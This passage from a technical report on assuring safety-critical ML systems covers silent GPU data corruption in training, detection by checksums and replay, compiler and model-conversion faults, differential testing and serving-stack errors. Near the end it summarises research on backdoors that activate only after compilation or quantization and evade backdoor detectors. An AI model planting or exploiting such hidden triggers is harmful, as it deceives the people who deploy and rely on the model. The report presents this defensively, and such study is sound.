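and should therefore expect 21.6 × 0.51 ≈ 11 incidents, about one every eight days. Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so the developer would notice about two of the eleven without special checks.

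The estimate is reliable only to within a factor of about three. ByteDance found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and 5 in the second, as it removed bad GPUs. If both halves were equally busy, these rates would give about 16 and 6 incidents for the same run. Meta had six visible failures in 54 days of Llama 3 training (20.7 million GPU-hours), while ByteDance's rate predicts about two.

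The risk is low for a small model. A team that trains a runway detector on eight GPUs for a week uses 1,344 GPU-hours and has roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of an incident.

### What a corrupted run looks like

Some faults are easy to notice. A wrong bit can turn a number into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so when the chips combine their gradients, one bad value spreads to the whole cluster and the job stops.

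Other hardware errors look like software bugs. In one ByteDance job, a GPU wrote wrong values into a table while sorting tokens between parts of the model, and the program crashed a few lines later in correct code. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of them, at a different step each time, and stayed normal in the other four. A software bug would normally cause the jump at the same step in every run. Zheng and colleagues say that engineers often spend days or weeks debugging the code before they suspect the chip.

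The 15 incidents with no visible symptom are the most worrying for an assurance case, because the run finishes and the weights look fine.

### Planted faults

Researchers study how silent faults affect a model by causing them deliberately. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded over 6,000 error patterns that the chip's protections missed, and replayed them in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. Depending on the setting, 57% to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Faults that affected at most 1% of steps did not measurably worsen perplexity.

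In one 16-bit number format, with the fault active at every step, the median run scored 28.58, compared with 28.54 for a healthy run, but the worst 5% scored 192 or more. Some runs that produced no NaN settled at a higher loss than they should have. In others, the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run. Two healthy runs can also drift apart, so that distance alone is weak evidence of damage. The stronger evidence is that the models with normal loss curves but drifting weights did worse on two language tests.

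The harm a fault does also depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in different parts of two small language models. In the attention part of such a model, how well one token's "query" matches another token's "key" determines how much the first token draws on the second. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other forward calculations caused large jumps in the loss that later training steps repaired. An alarm triggered by jumps in the loss would therefore detect the less harmful faults and tend to miss the more harmful ones.

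In the backward calculation, the damage depended mainly on the size of the gradients. Bfloat16, a common training format, uses eight bits for the exponent, which sets a number's scale. Flipping one exponent bit of 0.1 can give 1.6, 0.0004 or 3.4 × 10³⁷, depending on the bit. Tiny gradients have more zeros in the relevant exponent bits, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. Xia and colleagues multiply the gradients by a power of two during the calculation so that most flips shrink values, which does much less harm.

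These experiments have limits. Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each number they corrupted, but real defects often produce regular patterns of errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate and recorded such patterns, including multi-bit flips and clustered errors. One bad GPU supplies a sixteenth of the averaged gradient in a run of 16 GPUs and far less in a run of 10,000, but a single NaN ruins either run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used real machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. It confirmed that monitoring the loss can miss corruption and that, in extreme cases, corruption can ruin the model.

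A model is in one respect more vulnerable to hardware errors in use than in training, because no later training step corrects an error and no other chip's result dilutes it. Meta warns that one faulty chip can give wrong answers to thousands of users and let through outputs that violate privacy or integrity rules. One of Meta's countermeasures records the normal range of each neuron's output and flags values outside that range on a sample of requests.

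### Screening and tests in the field

Before a GPU joins a cluster, operators run the vendor's diagnostics and stress tests on it. These tests find the worst chips but miss many others. Zheng and colleagues found that hardware diagnostic tools caught 30% of ByteDance's known defective GPUs and that a popular stress test caught 20%. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's thorough diagnostics on eight faulty machines and caught two. Those eight had already passed screening, so the result understates how well screening works on an untested batch. An earlier study put the detection rate for screening at about 70%.

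Initial screening also misses defects that develop with use. Only a quarter of the defects ByteDance found appeared during the initial stress tests. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% after about a year of use. According to the vendor's analysis, heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance in the circuits.

Operators therefore keep testing. Meta runs dedicated tests during maintenance and covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. It also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, which covers the fleet in days. Meta (2022) reported that within 15 days these short tests found 70% of the corruptions that the dedicated tests took about six months to find, and that only the dedicated tests found the rest. A third program looks for crashes that cluster on one core.

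Passing tests after a restart is weak evidence that hardware is sound. One of ByteDance's GPUs failed a memory test, passed every test after a reboot, and corrupted results again a month later.

### Recomputing steps on other chips

The surest check is to repeat part of the real training on different hardware. At randomly chosen steps, Meta has spare "shadow" machines start from the same checkpoint as the live ones and repeat their work. If the results differ, Meta halts the run, investigates only the machines whose results don't match, and continues on new ones.

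The comparison works best if healthy chips agree bit for bit, which requires the framework to fix the random seeds, the choice of numerical routines and the order in which chips add up their gradients. Zheng and colleagues found that doing this changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, although engineers often expect a larger slowdown.

SDCHunter starts only when something looks wrong, so a fault that raises no suspicion does not trigger it. It splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of chips. It found 91% of planted faults. It also found every confirmed faulty GPU in a set of real cases, but this is weaker evidence because the set contains only faults that somebody had already noticed.

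Sampling takes longer to find rare faults than frequent ones. If a developer recomputes one step in 100 and a chip corrupts every step, the check should catch the fault after about 100 steps. If the chip corrupts one step in 10,000, the check should catch it after about a million steps.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip takes fewer resources. Xia and colleagues do this for the queries and keys. Many frameworks already recompute intermediate results during the backward calculation to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two versions with little extra computation. The comparison found 12 of ByteDance's 18 incidents because those GPUs did not make the same mistake twice. It would miss a chip that makes the same error every time, so a count based on this method would leave that chip out.

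### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and there is a cheap way to check a product without repeating it. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The product is

C = AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The sums of its rows are 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. The same two numbers come from a shorter route. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by that column:

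- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Suppose a faulty unit returns 58 instead of 50. The second row of C then adds up to 101, but the short route still gives 93, so the error is in the second row. For the columns, the short route gives 62 and 72, but the faulty C gives 62 and 80. The wrong entry is therefore in the second column, and it is 8 too high.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the row check takes n². With n = 4,000, the check needs 1/4,000 as many multiplications. It would miss two errors in the same row that cancel out, but such errors are unlikely.

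Rounding is the main difficulty. In bfloat16, the two ways of computing the checksum rarely agree exactly, even on a healthy chip, and a tolerance loose enough to allow for this also lets real faults through. GPUs add up the products in 32-bit precision and round to 16 bits only at the end, so Lei and colleagues compute the checksum before the final rounding. This let them detect errors about 10,000 times smaller. All of ByteDance's confirmed detections by checksum came from the 32-bit version, and none from the 16-bit one.

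When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the suspicious row and recalculates it while the GPU waits for other chips. It reports a fault only if the recalculated numbers differ. ByteDance knows of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed. That GPU corrupted a part of the model that AEGIS does not monitor. AEGIS also caught a bug in the training framework that overwrote memory, so an alarm does not always mean a bad chip.

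### Quarantine and rollback

After an alarm, engineers have to find the faulty chip. Meta repeats short training runs on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster. In theory, halving the cluster 14 times isolates one faulty GPU among 10,000, but only if the fault appears every time that GPU is tested. On one faulty ByteDance GPU, a small test model trained 50 times gave a wrong loss once. At that rate, engineers would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault again.

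ByteDance therefore removes the whole suspicious group of machines and restarts the job without them, then replays the recorded work offline until it finds the faulty GPU. Lei and colleagues observed that every fault recurred on the same device, so a chip with a confirmed fault should not return to training after a reboot.

The run must then go back to a checkpoint from before the corruption. If a checksum caught the fault at once, the latest checkpoint will do. If the alarm came from the loss curve, it probably came late. In tests with planted faults, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of cases, on average 127 steps after the fault. The safe choice is the last checkpoint that other chips can reproduce bit for bit. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault affecting one step in 10,000 may spoil ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices, so a team that deletes old checkpoints may have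 no clean one left. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) avoids most of this by watching for unusual weight updates and recomputing the latest step after any it finds, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

| Measure | Published cost |
|---|---|
| Vendor diagnostics before use | Several hours per GPU |
| Tests in the field | Maintenance time, plus milliseconds to seconds beside normal work; no percentage published |
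| Replay on other chips | Up to 3.9% during the replay (Zheng and colleagues); Meta gives no figure for shadow machines but calls the extra infrastructure considerable |
| Repeating queries and keys on the same chip, with monitoring of the rest | 1.65% to 6.76% (Xia and colleagues) |
| Checksums and fingerprints | 0.86% on a sample of operations; on all of them, 1.61% for row checks and 2.35% for rows and columns (Lei and colleagues) |
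| Quarantine | Job resumes within an hour; another hour offline to find the GPU |
| Rollback | 0.01% to 1.5% of the run repeated, by an estimate its authors call optimistic |

Permanent checksums give the most benefit for their overhead in a large run, because they check the real data and don't need a symptom to trigger them. A team with a network as small as the runway detector can use a simpler method, which is to repeat the whole training on a second machine with deterministic settings and compare the weights bit for bit. The team should also run the final test on two machines, since a faulty GPU could miscalculate the scores as easily as the weights.

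Similar training losses on different chips are weak evidence that the chips compute correctly. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* cites training losses within 0.3% of each other on AMD and NVIDIA chips as evidence that its fixes preserve correctness. That agreement rules out gross errors, but Tyagi and colleagues produced damaged models whose loss looked normal.

### Chips for cars and aircraft

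A data centre can tolerate a few bad chips because it can go back to a checkpoint, but a steering assistant can't, so chips for safety functions in cars have to detect an error within a fraction of a second. A common design uses a pair of lockstep cores. Both run the same instructions, usually a few clock cycles apart so that a brief disturbance does not hit both at the same point, and a comparison circuit checks every result. If the results differ, the chip reports a fault and the car switches to a safe state. Adding a second core is acceptable for a small control processor, but duplicating a large matrix unit takes far more hardware, so checksums are more attractive there.

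ISO 26262 also sets targets for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, which should occur less than once in 10 million hours at ASIL C and once in 100 million hours at ASIL D. ByteDance's rate is about one corruption in 2 million GPU-hours, or about five times the ASIL C limit and fifty times the ASIL D limit. The comparison is rough because many wrong results would never endanger anyone and the ISO limit covers a whole safety function. It still suggests that a carmaker could not use a data-centre GPU in the steering assistant without checking its results.

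DO-254 covers the design of complex electronic hardware on aircraft. As with DO-178C for software, developers are expected to trace requirements through the design to the tests, with more rigour at higher assurance levels. It addresses design errors, while applicants deal with random failures in the aircraft's safety assessment.

A buyer can't trace the design of a commercial GPU because the maker keeps it secret. One alternative is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, uses an open design for a matrix unit on an FPGA. The design originally depended on the compiler Apache TVM, one of the options Xwing named for its runway detector. TVM's many transformations are hard to trace, so the team replaced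 it with a simpler compiler that saves the result of every stage for inspection. So far they have run only LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, and only in simulators.

The design multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits, so it doesn't round until the final step. As a side effect, the row check from the 2-by-2 example would hold exactly, without a tolerance for rounding error, and would detect a single wrong bit in a sum.

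DO-254 covers airborne hardware, so it does not apply to the GPUs that trained the network. An applicant who wants credit for the training run has to provide evidence from the data centre, such as checksum logs, a list of the GPUs removed during the run and a replay that reproduces the final checkpoint on other machines.

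## Checking model conversion and compilation

Once a team trusts its checkpoint, it still has to convert and compile the model for the onboard chip. Engineers can check these steps more directly than training because the finished code should compute what the checkpoint computes.

### From checkpoint to machine code

Developers usually write a model as a Python program. Export turns this program into a graph, which lists the mathematical operations and how results flow between them. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, builds the graph while the program runs by reading the program's instructions and picking out the operations. The compiler also has to preserve the effects of any counters, conditions or random seeds in the program, even though they are not part of the mathematics.

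The compiler then rewrites the graph to make it faster. It removes operations whose results nothing uses, simplifies formulas and fuses neighbouring operations so that the chip does not have to store and reload the result in between. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, traced a small case. The original network multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds 0.3, and the next operation subtracts 0.1 and divides by √1.0. The compiler replaces all of this with a single operation:

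((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1 × x + 0.2

Quantization, if the team uses it, happens at export or during compilation.

In the last stage, code generation, the compiler breaks large operations into simpler ones, decides how to arrange the numbers in memory and writes low-level code. For CPUs, torch.compile writes C++ and compiles it with a general-purpose compiler such as GCC. For GPUs, it uses Triton, a language with its own compiler. A fault in GCC or Triton can therefore cause errors in the compiled model.

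### Silent faults in ML compilers

The first systematic study of ML compiler bugs, published in 2021, covered 603 bugs in TVM, Facebook's Glow and Intel's nGraph. Nearly a fifth concerned data types, such as the number format of an array. According to Li and colleagues, 151 of 575 bugs in that study (26%) made the compiled model give wrong outputs.

Those three compilers receive a finished graph, whereas torch.compile has to extract the graph from a running program, which can introduce further errors. In the year to April 2025, PyTorch's developers marked 296 bug reports as high priority. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of the 138 (41%) described wrong outputs with no error message. This share does not prove that torch.compile is less reliable than the older compilers, since developers probably give high priority to bugs that corrupt results.

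Li and colleagues then went through 2,542 reports from two years and kept 116 silent faults that the developers had confirmed and explained.

| Where the fault arose | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the graph, or reusing an old one | 23 | The compiler ignored a counter that had moved on |
| Transforming operations and generating code | 44 | The C++ code lacked a special case, which made one function less accurate |
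| Managing memory | 39 | A loop read the neighbouring number instead of the one a row further on |
| Precision, compiler settings and outside libraries | 10 | A GCC setting allowed inexact arithmetic that the uncompiled model does not use |

In the counter fault, a model was supposed to return the next entry of a list each time it ran. Six runs should have given 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The compiled model gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler reused a graph in which the position in the list no longer changed. A test of four or fewer runs would have passed.

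The largest group, with 25 faults, came from programs that overwrite numbers in memory while another variable still refers to them. For example, when a program removed the minus signs from an array's numbers through a second variable that shared the array's memory, the compiled version changed only the second variable.

### Why automatic testing misses them

Several research tools look for compiler bugs by generating large numbers of small models and comparing their outputs before and after compilation. Li and colleagues ran five of these tools on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7 to see how many of 77 reproducible silent faults they would find. Together the tools found 26, and the two best found 12 each.

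The tools missed all 15 faults in capturing or reusing graphs. Finding four of these requires a special test, such as running the model repeatedly with different inputs, but most of the tools run a compiled model only once. The other 11 depend on Python features, such as a loop counter or a change of global settings, that the generated models rarely contain. The tools also missed 16 of 22 memory faults. They used nearly all the relevant operations, but not in the combinations that trigger these faults.

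AlignGuard, the tool that Li and colleagues built in response, uses past bugs to generate new tests. A language model reads the report and the repair of a past fault and writes a rule for changing a test, for example by overwriting part of an array that another variable shares. A smaller language model applies such rules to 341 working tests from PyTorch's own test suite. After people had removed false alarms and duplicates, 23 new silent faults remained. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, marked 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 by the time the paper appeared. In one of the 23, a model copied the row [0, 2] into a larger table, swapped the two numbers in the copy and added the original row. The right answer is [2, 0] + [0, 2] = [2, 2]. The compiled model returned [4, 0], which is the result if the swap also changes the original.

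So a widely used compiler still had many silent faults that nobody had reported. The count does not measure how often a typical model compiles wrongly, because the tests deliberately combine awkward features. A team can use the same list of triggers to review its own model. The runway detector probably has few of these triggers, since it handles each image separately and its input size is fixed. A language model that stores earlier results between words has more.

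### Conversion changed labels and optimization did not

*Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (Louloudakis, 2025) measures how converters, optimization settings and chips affect ready-made networks. Louloudakis converted three well-known image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) from each of four formats (PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, a version for small devices) to the other three, for a total of 36 conversions. He compared each network's top label before and after conversion on 5,500 pictures.

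Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed and 10 left all the labels unchanged. The other 15 finished without reporting an error, but the converted networks gave different labels from the originals. In 11 of those 15, the labels changed on more than 35% of the pictures, and in one they changed on every picture.

Louloudakis found that converting InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite changed 4% of the labels. The converted model labeled a black grouse as a bee and a cottontail rabbit as a llama. The weights had changed by 0.0003 on average and by 0.011 at most, and restoring the original weights removed every disagreement. He traced the fault to the converter, which had quantized the weights by default without a warning, and to a later conversion to ONNX, which had mishandled the result. Comparing the weights before and after the conversion would have exposed the fault without any test images.

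He also built a repair tool, FetaFix, which compares the two versions' input handling, layer settings and weights and copies the original's values where they differ. It repaired 93% of the faulty conversions. Models can be converted without loss, since the published TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite versions of these networks score the same. His results come from common open-source converters with default settings, which is how many teams would use them.

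The results for compilation were much better. Louloudakis compiled the networks with TVM at three optimization levels and ran them on four GPUs, from a server chip to a mobile one. No top label changed, although the highest level allows arithmetic that breaks the usual rounding rules. If no label changes across 5,500 pictures, a team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,800 similar pictures would get a different top label. The test would not have caught changes in the lower-ranked labels or in the scores, and three classifiers are a small sample. A compiler fault did reach a production chatbot in 2025.

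The highest optimization level slowed one network by 81% on a mobile board, although similar settings sped up networks on the server. A team that must process each image within 100 milliseconds therefore also has to measure running time on the target chip.

### Differential testing with a tolerance

The basic procedure is to run the checkpoint and the compiled network on the same inputs and compare. For the runway detector, it could go like this:

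1. Record the checkpoint and the version and settings of every tool, including the settings that the ML compiler passes to GCC.
2. Compare the weights and layer settings after export and before fusion. Without quantization, the weights should match bit for bit.
3. Feed the same raw images to both versions, so that differences in resizing or colour handling also show up.
4. Compare the outputs of each layer as well as the final corners, and look for the first layer where the two versions part.
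5. Repeat the comparison with several images at once and with many runs in a row, if the product will work that way.

Rounding means that two correct versions rarely agree exactly, so engineers set a tolerance, usually with an absolute part A and a relative part R:

|a − b| ≤ A + R × |b|

Here b is the original output and a is the compiled one. With an absolute tolerance A = 0.001 and a relative tolerance R = 0.0001, an output of 20 may change by up to 0.003 and an output near zero by up to about 0.001. The relative tolerance keeps ordinary rounding from causing failures on large outputs, and the absolute tolerance does the same for outputs near zero.

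The tolerance has to be larger than the difference between the outputs of two correct set-ups, such as the uncompiled model on two kinds of processor, and smaller than the product's safety limit, for instance half a pixel for a runway corner. If the compiled detector moves a corner by 0.3 pixels when ordinary rounding would account for only 0.001, the result is within the safety limit, but the team should still find the cause, because a miscompilation that moves a corner slightly in one image could move it much further in another.

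The comparison also depends on a reliable reference. Zhang and Hua point out in *ORTHRUS* that PyTorch, which many tests use as the reference, has serious bugs. They instead compile the same model twice with the same compiler, adding operations to the second copy that leave the result unchanged but hide the patterns the compiler would normally optimize. If the two copies' outputs differ by more than a small tolerance, an optimization is probably at fault. Because both copies run in the same environment, correct versions differ less and the tolerance can be tighter.

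A known TVM bug shows how the method works. A model converted a whole number to a true-or-false value and back, so 7 became "true" and then 1. TVM merged the two conversions into one and returned 7. Adding an operation between the conversions in one copy of the model keeps TVM from merging them, so the two copies give different answers. In 12 hours of testing, Zhang and Hua found 21 bugs in TVM and ONNX Runtime, a widely used inference engine, and 9 of them did not cause a crash. The method misses faults that affect both copies, such as an error in the part of the compiler that loads the model. A careful team would therefore also compare the compiled model with the uncompiled one.

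The team should also check whether its test images would reveal a miscompilation. Louloudakis's MutateNN plants faults in the code that TVM generates for a GPU, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many labels change. Faults in conditions and drastic changes of number type considerably degraded the model's results. If a planted fault changes no output on the team's images, the test set is too small or too easy to reveal a real fault of that kind.

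### The margin argument

A team often needs to know whether a small numerical difference could change a decision. Suppose that compiling a classifier changes each score by at most δ. In the worst case, the top score falls by δ and the runner-up rises by δ, so the gap between them shrinks by 2δ. If the original gap is larger than 2δ, the label cannot change.

Suppose the sign reader gives "mandatory instruction" a score of 2.31 and "information" 2.27, a gap of 0.04:

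- With δ = 0.01, the scores can move to 2.30 and 2.28 at worst, and the label stays the same.
- With δ = 0.03, they can move to 2.28 and 2.30, and the label may change.

Conversely, if the compiled network's top two scores are more than 2δ apart, the original network would have chosen the same label. Software on the aircraft could therefore flag every image with a smaller gap as uncertain. A detector that reports a sign only when its score passes a threshold needs a similar check. If the compiled network's score is more than δ from the threshold, the original network's score is on the same side.

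The argument is only as reliable as the value of δ. Engineers can measure δ on test images, but they don't need it there because they can compare the labels directly. For new images, they need a δ that holds for every input the product might receive, which testing cannot prove. They can estimate one by multiplying the largest deviation in a varied test by a safety factor. They can also examine the test images with the smallest gaps one by one, since a miscompilation would change their labels first.

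The runway detector returns positions instead of labels, so the margin argument does not apply to its corners. The team compares δ for the corners directly with the half-pixel limit.

### What quantization does to the margin

Quantization produces far larger deviations than compilation alone. If the final scores are 8-bit numbers with a scale of 0.05, rounding can move each score by up to 0.025, in addition to any error from earlier layers. Any two scores less than 0.05 apart are then at risk, including the two in the example above. Those two would become 2.30 and 2.25, so the label would stay the same, but scores of 2.31 and 2.28 would both become 2.30 and the software would have to break the tie.

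Values outside the expected range are a greater danger. Suppose the quantizer's sample images produce values up to 6.35 in one layer. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the quantizer chooses a scale of 6.35 / 127 = 0.05. If a brightly lit runway at night later produces a value of 9, the quantized network stores it as 6.35. If one odd sample image had produced a value of 63.5, the scale would be 0.5, and every value between -0.25 and 0.25 would round to zero. The size of the first error depends on the new image, so no measurement on the sample images can bound it. The test images have to include conditions that push the network's internal values to their extremes, and the team should log how often values hit the limit.

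Average accuracy is a weak check on conversion and compilation. In Louloudakis's InceptionV3 case, the two versions of the model disagreed on 4% of labels overall, but on every picture of one breed of dog. The team should therefore compare the two versions separately for each class of sign, each airport and each type of weather.

Quantization can also activate behaviour that someone planted in a model. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier papers on models that behave normally until they are quantized, and then respond to a hidden trigger. Tests on the unquantized checkpoint would not find such a trigger, so behavioural tests should run on the quantized model.

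### When a correct compiler changes the answer

Chen and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) tested whether an official, unmodified compiler can change what a model does. They compiled three image classifiers with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. On 100 random test pictures per classifier, the outputs of every compiled version differed numerically from the original's, but by less than one part in a million, and all the labels stayed the same.

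They call this observable decision equivalence, meaning that the labels match on the tested inputs. True decision equivalence would require the same label for every possible input. A test with 100 pictures could easily miss a change that affects 1% of inputs. More importantly, random pictures are unlikely to fall close to a boundary between two labels, where a tiny deviation can change the result.

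The team then studied 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, including one with more than 220 million downloads. In 31 of them it found natural triggers, which are input patterns that nobody planted but that change the model's prediction after compilation. The compilers had reordered arithmetic, which changes rounding but is not a bug in the usual sense.

This result is stronger evidence of a security risk than of a risk of accidents, because the researchers searched for the triggers on purpose. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary images would rarely cause the problem. The largest deviation on the random pictures was about 0.0000004, so only images with a gap below 0.0000008 are at risk. If gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 10, about 1 image in 12 million would qualify. A camera that takes ten images a second would meet one after more than 300 hours, and the network would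 have been undecided about that image anyway. The rate could be much higher for a larger model or a coarser number format, which deviate more.

The paper also demonstrates a deliberate attack using models with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern, that had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. The researchers tested it on six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the uncompiled models. The models gave the same predictions on ordinary inputs before and after compilation, so differential testing on ordinary images would have passed them. A team that uses models from a supplier it does not fully trust should run its security tests on the compiled versions and control where its models come from.

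### Checking each translation

Translation validation aims to cover all inputs for one particular compilation, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A separate program tries to prove that the compiler's output is equivalent to its input. The team rejects the output if the proof fails, so it doesn't need to trust the compiler, however complicated the compiler is.

Graph rewrites suit this approach because each one is a small algebraic change. For the fused operation that Chen and colleagues traced, a validator can show that both sides equal 0.1 × x + 0.2 for every x. For TVM's merged conversions, it would find that an input of 7 gives 1 on one side and 7 on the other, and reject the rewrite.

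Like the equivalence proofs for split models, though, this proof holds only for exact numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic at x = 0, the left side of the fused formula gives 0.19999999999999998 and the right side gives 0.2. A validator that required identical bits would reject nearly every useful optimization of floating-point code. A team can combine a proof that the rewritten formula is right with a differential test that checks whether rounding error stays within the tolerance. Quantized networks are easier, because whole-number sums are exact in any order as long as they fit the format. The validator then needs special care only where the chip scales a sum back to 8 bits.

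Framatome, a French reactor manufacturer, uses translation validation when building the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency (Berard and Kreckel, 2026, *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*). Engineers draw a diagram of blocks, such as adders and switches, connected by signal lines. One program translates the diagram into C code, and a second, independent program checks the result.

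The checking program reads the diagram and the C code and confirms that they contain the same blocks, inputs, outputs and connections. It then checks the order in which the blocks run. If an adder feeds a multiplier, for example, the code must run the adder first. Unconnected blocks may run in any order, so the program checks the order separately for each connection. It shares no source code with the code generator, so that the same hidden mistake cannot affect both. The toolchain compiles the C code only if the check succeeds.

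A neural network also consists of connected blocks, so this kind of check would suit a converter that keeps one block per layer. It would have caught a missing layer or a wrong connection in Louloudakis's conversions. To catch the changed weights, the checker would also have to compare every block's parameters, as Framatome's program does. When a compiler fuses layers, the blocks no longer match one to one, so the checker also needs the algebraic rules behind the compiler's rewrites.

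### Proven and traceable compilers

Framatome compiles the checked C code with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved mathematically that its optimizations preserve the meaning of the program. A proof checker verifies the proof again whenever someone builds CompCert from its source code. Some parts of the compiler, such as the code that expands memory copies into machine instructions, had no proof, so a mistake there could still produce wrong code. In studies that tested compilers on randomly generated programs, CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers.

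Berard and Kreckel improved a version of CompCert that combines proof with translation validation. An unproven program proposes faster code, and a proven checker accepts it only if it can show that the new code does the same thing as the original. Berard and Kreckel used this to speed up the memory copies and moved most of the unproven copying code into the proven part. In a test on 82 processors of a real reactor system, these changes and a small change to the code generator made the functions that route input signals 1.9 times faster on average. The new version is not yet in the product, and Framatome still tests the complete system.

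If a simple generator first turned a neural network into plain C code, CompCert could cover the last step, compiling that code for an ordinary processor. It does not check the generator or produce code for a GPU.

Some projects build simpler generators and compilers that engineers can follow step by step. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA replaced TVM with a simpler compiler for an existing open-source matrix accelerator. Two of them had earlier worked on ACETONE, a 2022 programming framework for predictable ML code in safety-critical systems. The new compiler rearranges a layer's data in a few fixed steps. It converts the image into a matrix, pads the matrix with zeros until its size is a multiple of 16, cuts it into blocks and writes the blocks to a file. In the first layer of LeNet-5, an image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a matrix of 784 rows and 25 columns, one row for each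 position of the 5-by-5 grid of weights. An engineer can open the intermediate result and check those numbers by hand.

The compiled network's output matched the expected result bit for bit in both simulators. This agreement on test inputs does not prove that the compilation is correct, although the paper says it does. The compiler handles only one layer at a time, so the team joined LeNet-5's five layers by hand. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 weights, whereas the networks in Louloudakis's experiments have millions.

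*Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, 2024) lists what AIDGE, an open-source platform for building and deploying neural networks, should offer for certification. Every step from splitting the data to compiling the code should give the same result when repeated. Each layer should carry the same label in the model and in the generated code, so that a reviewer can trace one to the other. These properties would make a converter's mistakes easier to find, but they would not guarantee that its output is correct. The paper presents its results as preliminary.

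| Approach | What it establishes | Largest case reported |
|---|---|---|
| Framatome's checking program | One piece of C code has the same blocks, connections and valid order as its diagram | Reactor control software; no neural network |
| CompCert | The machine code does what the C code specifies for every input, apart from the unproven parts | Reactor control software; no neural network |
| Compiler of Faure-Gignoux and colleagues | Engineers can trace each step; bit-exact results on simulated test inputs | LeNet-5, with layers joined by hand |
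| AIDGE, as Perotto and colleagues describe it | Nothing proven yet; aims for repeatable and traceable steps | None |

None of these could yet replace differential testing for a network like the runway detector. Proof is most realistic today for parts of the path: the algebra of each graph rewrite, the match between layers before and after conversion, and the C code for the small calculations around the network, such as the plausibility check on the aircraft's position.

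## Checking the model as it is served

A correctly compiled network can still give different answers in use, because the software that serves it also affects the result. The runway detector needs little of this software, but a large language model needs a lot. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants have published several accounts of models that got worse even though their weights hadn't changed.

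### From a message to an answer

A program first joins the conversation into a single text. It adds markers that show who wrote each part, and usually a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions. Engineers call this layout the chat template. Developers train the network on one template, so a server that uses another, or even adds a line break, gives the network input that differs from its training examples.

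A router then picks a server. Servers with the same weights may have different chips, compilers and libraries, and the operator may have set some of them up for very long conversations. The server processes the request in a batch with other users' requests, because a chip works most efficiently on many requests at once, and the batch size changes with the load. The server also caches intermediate results so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every reply. If the software that manages the conversation history drops part of it, the model continues without that part.

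The network returns a score z for every token it knows. Sampling code turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T controls how much the choice depends on chance. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it usually discards unlikely tokens and draws one of the rest at random. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The software then repeats the calculation for the next token.

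### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. In August 2025, users began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

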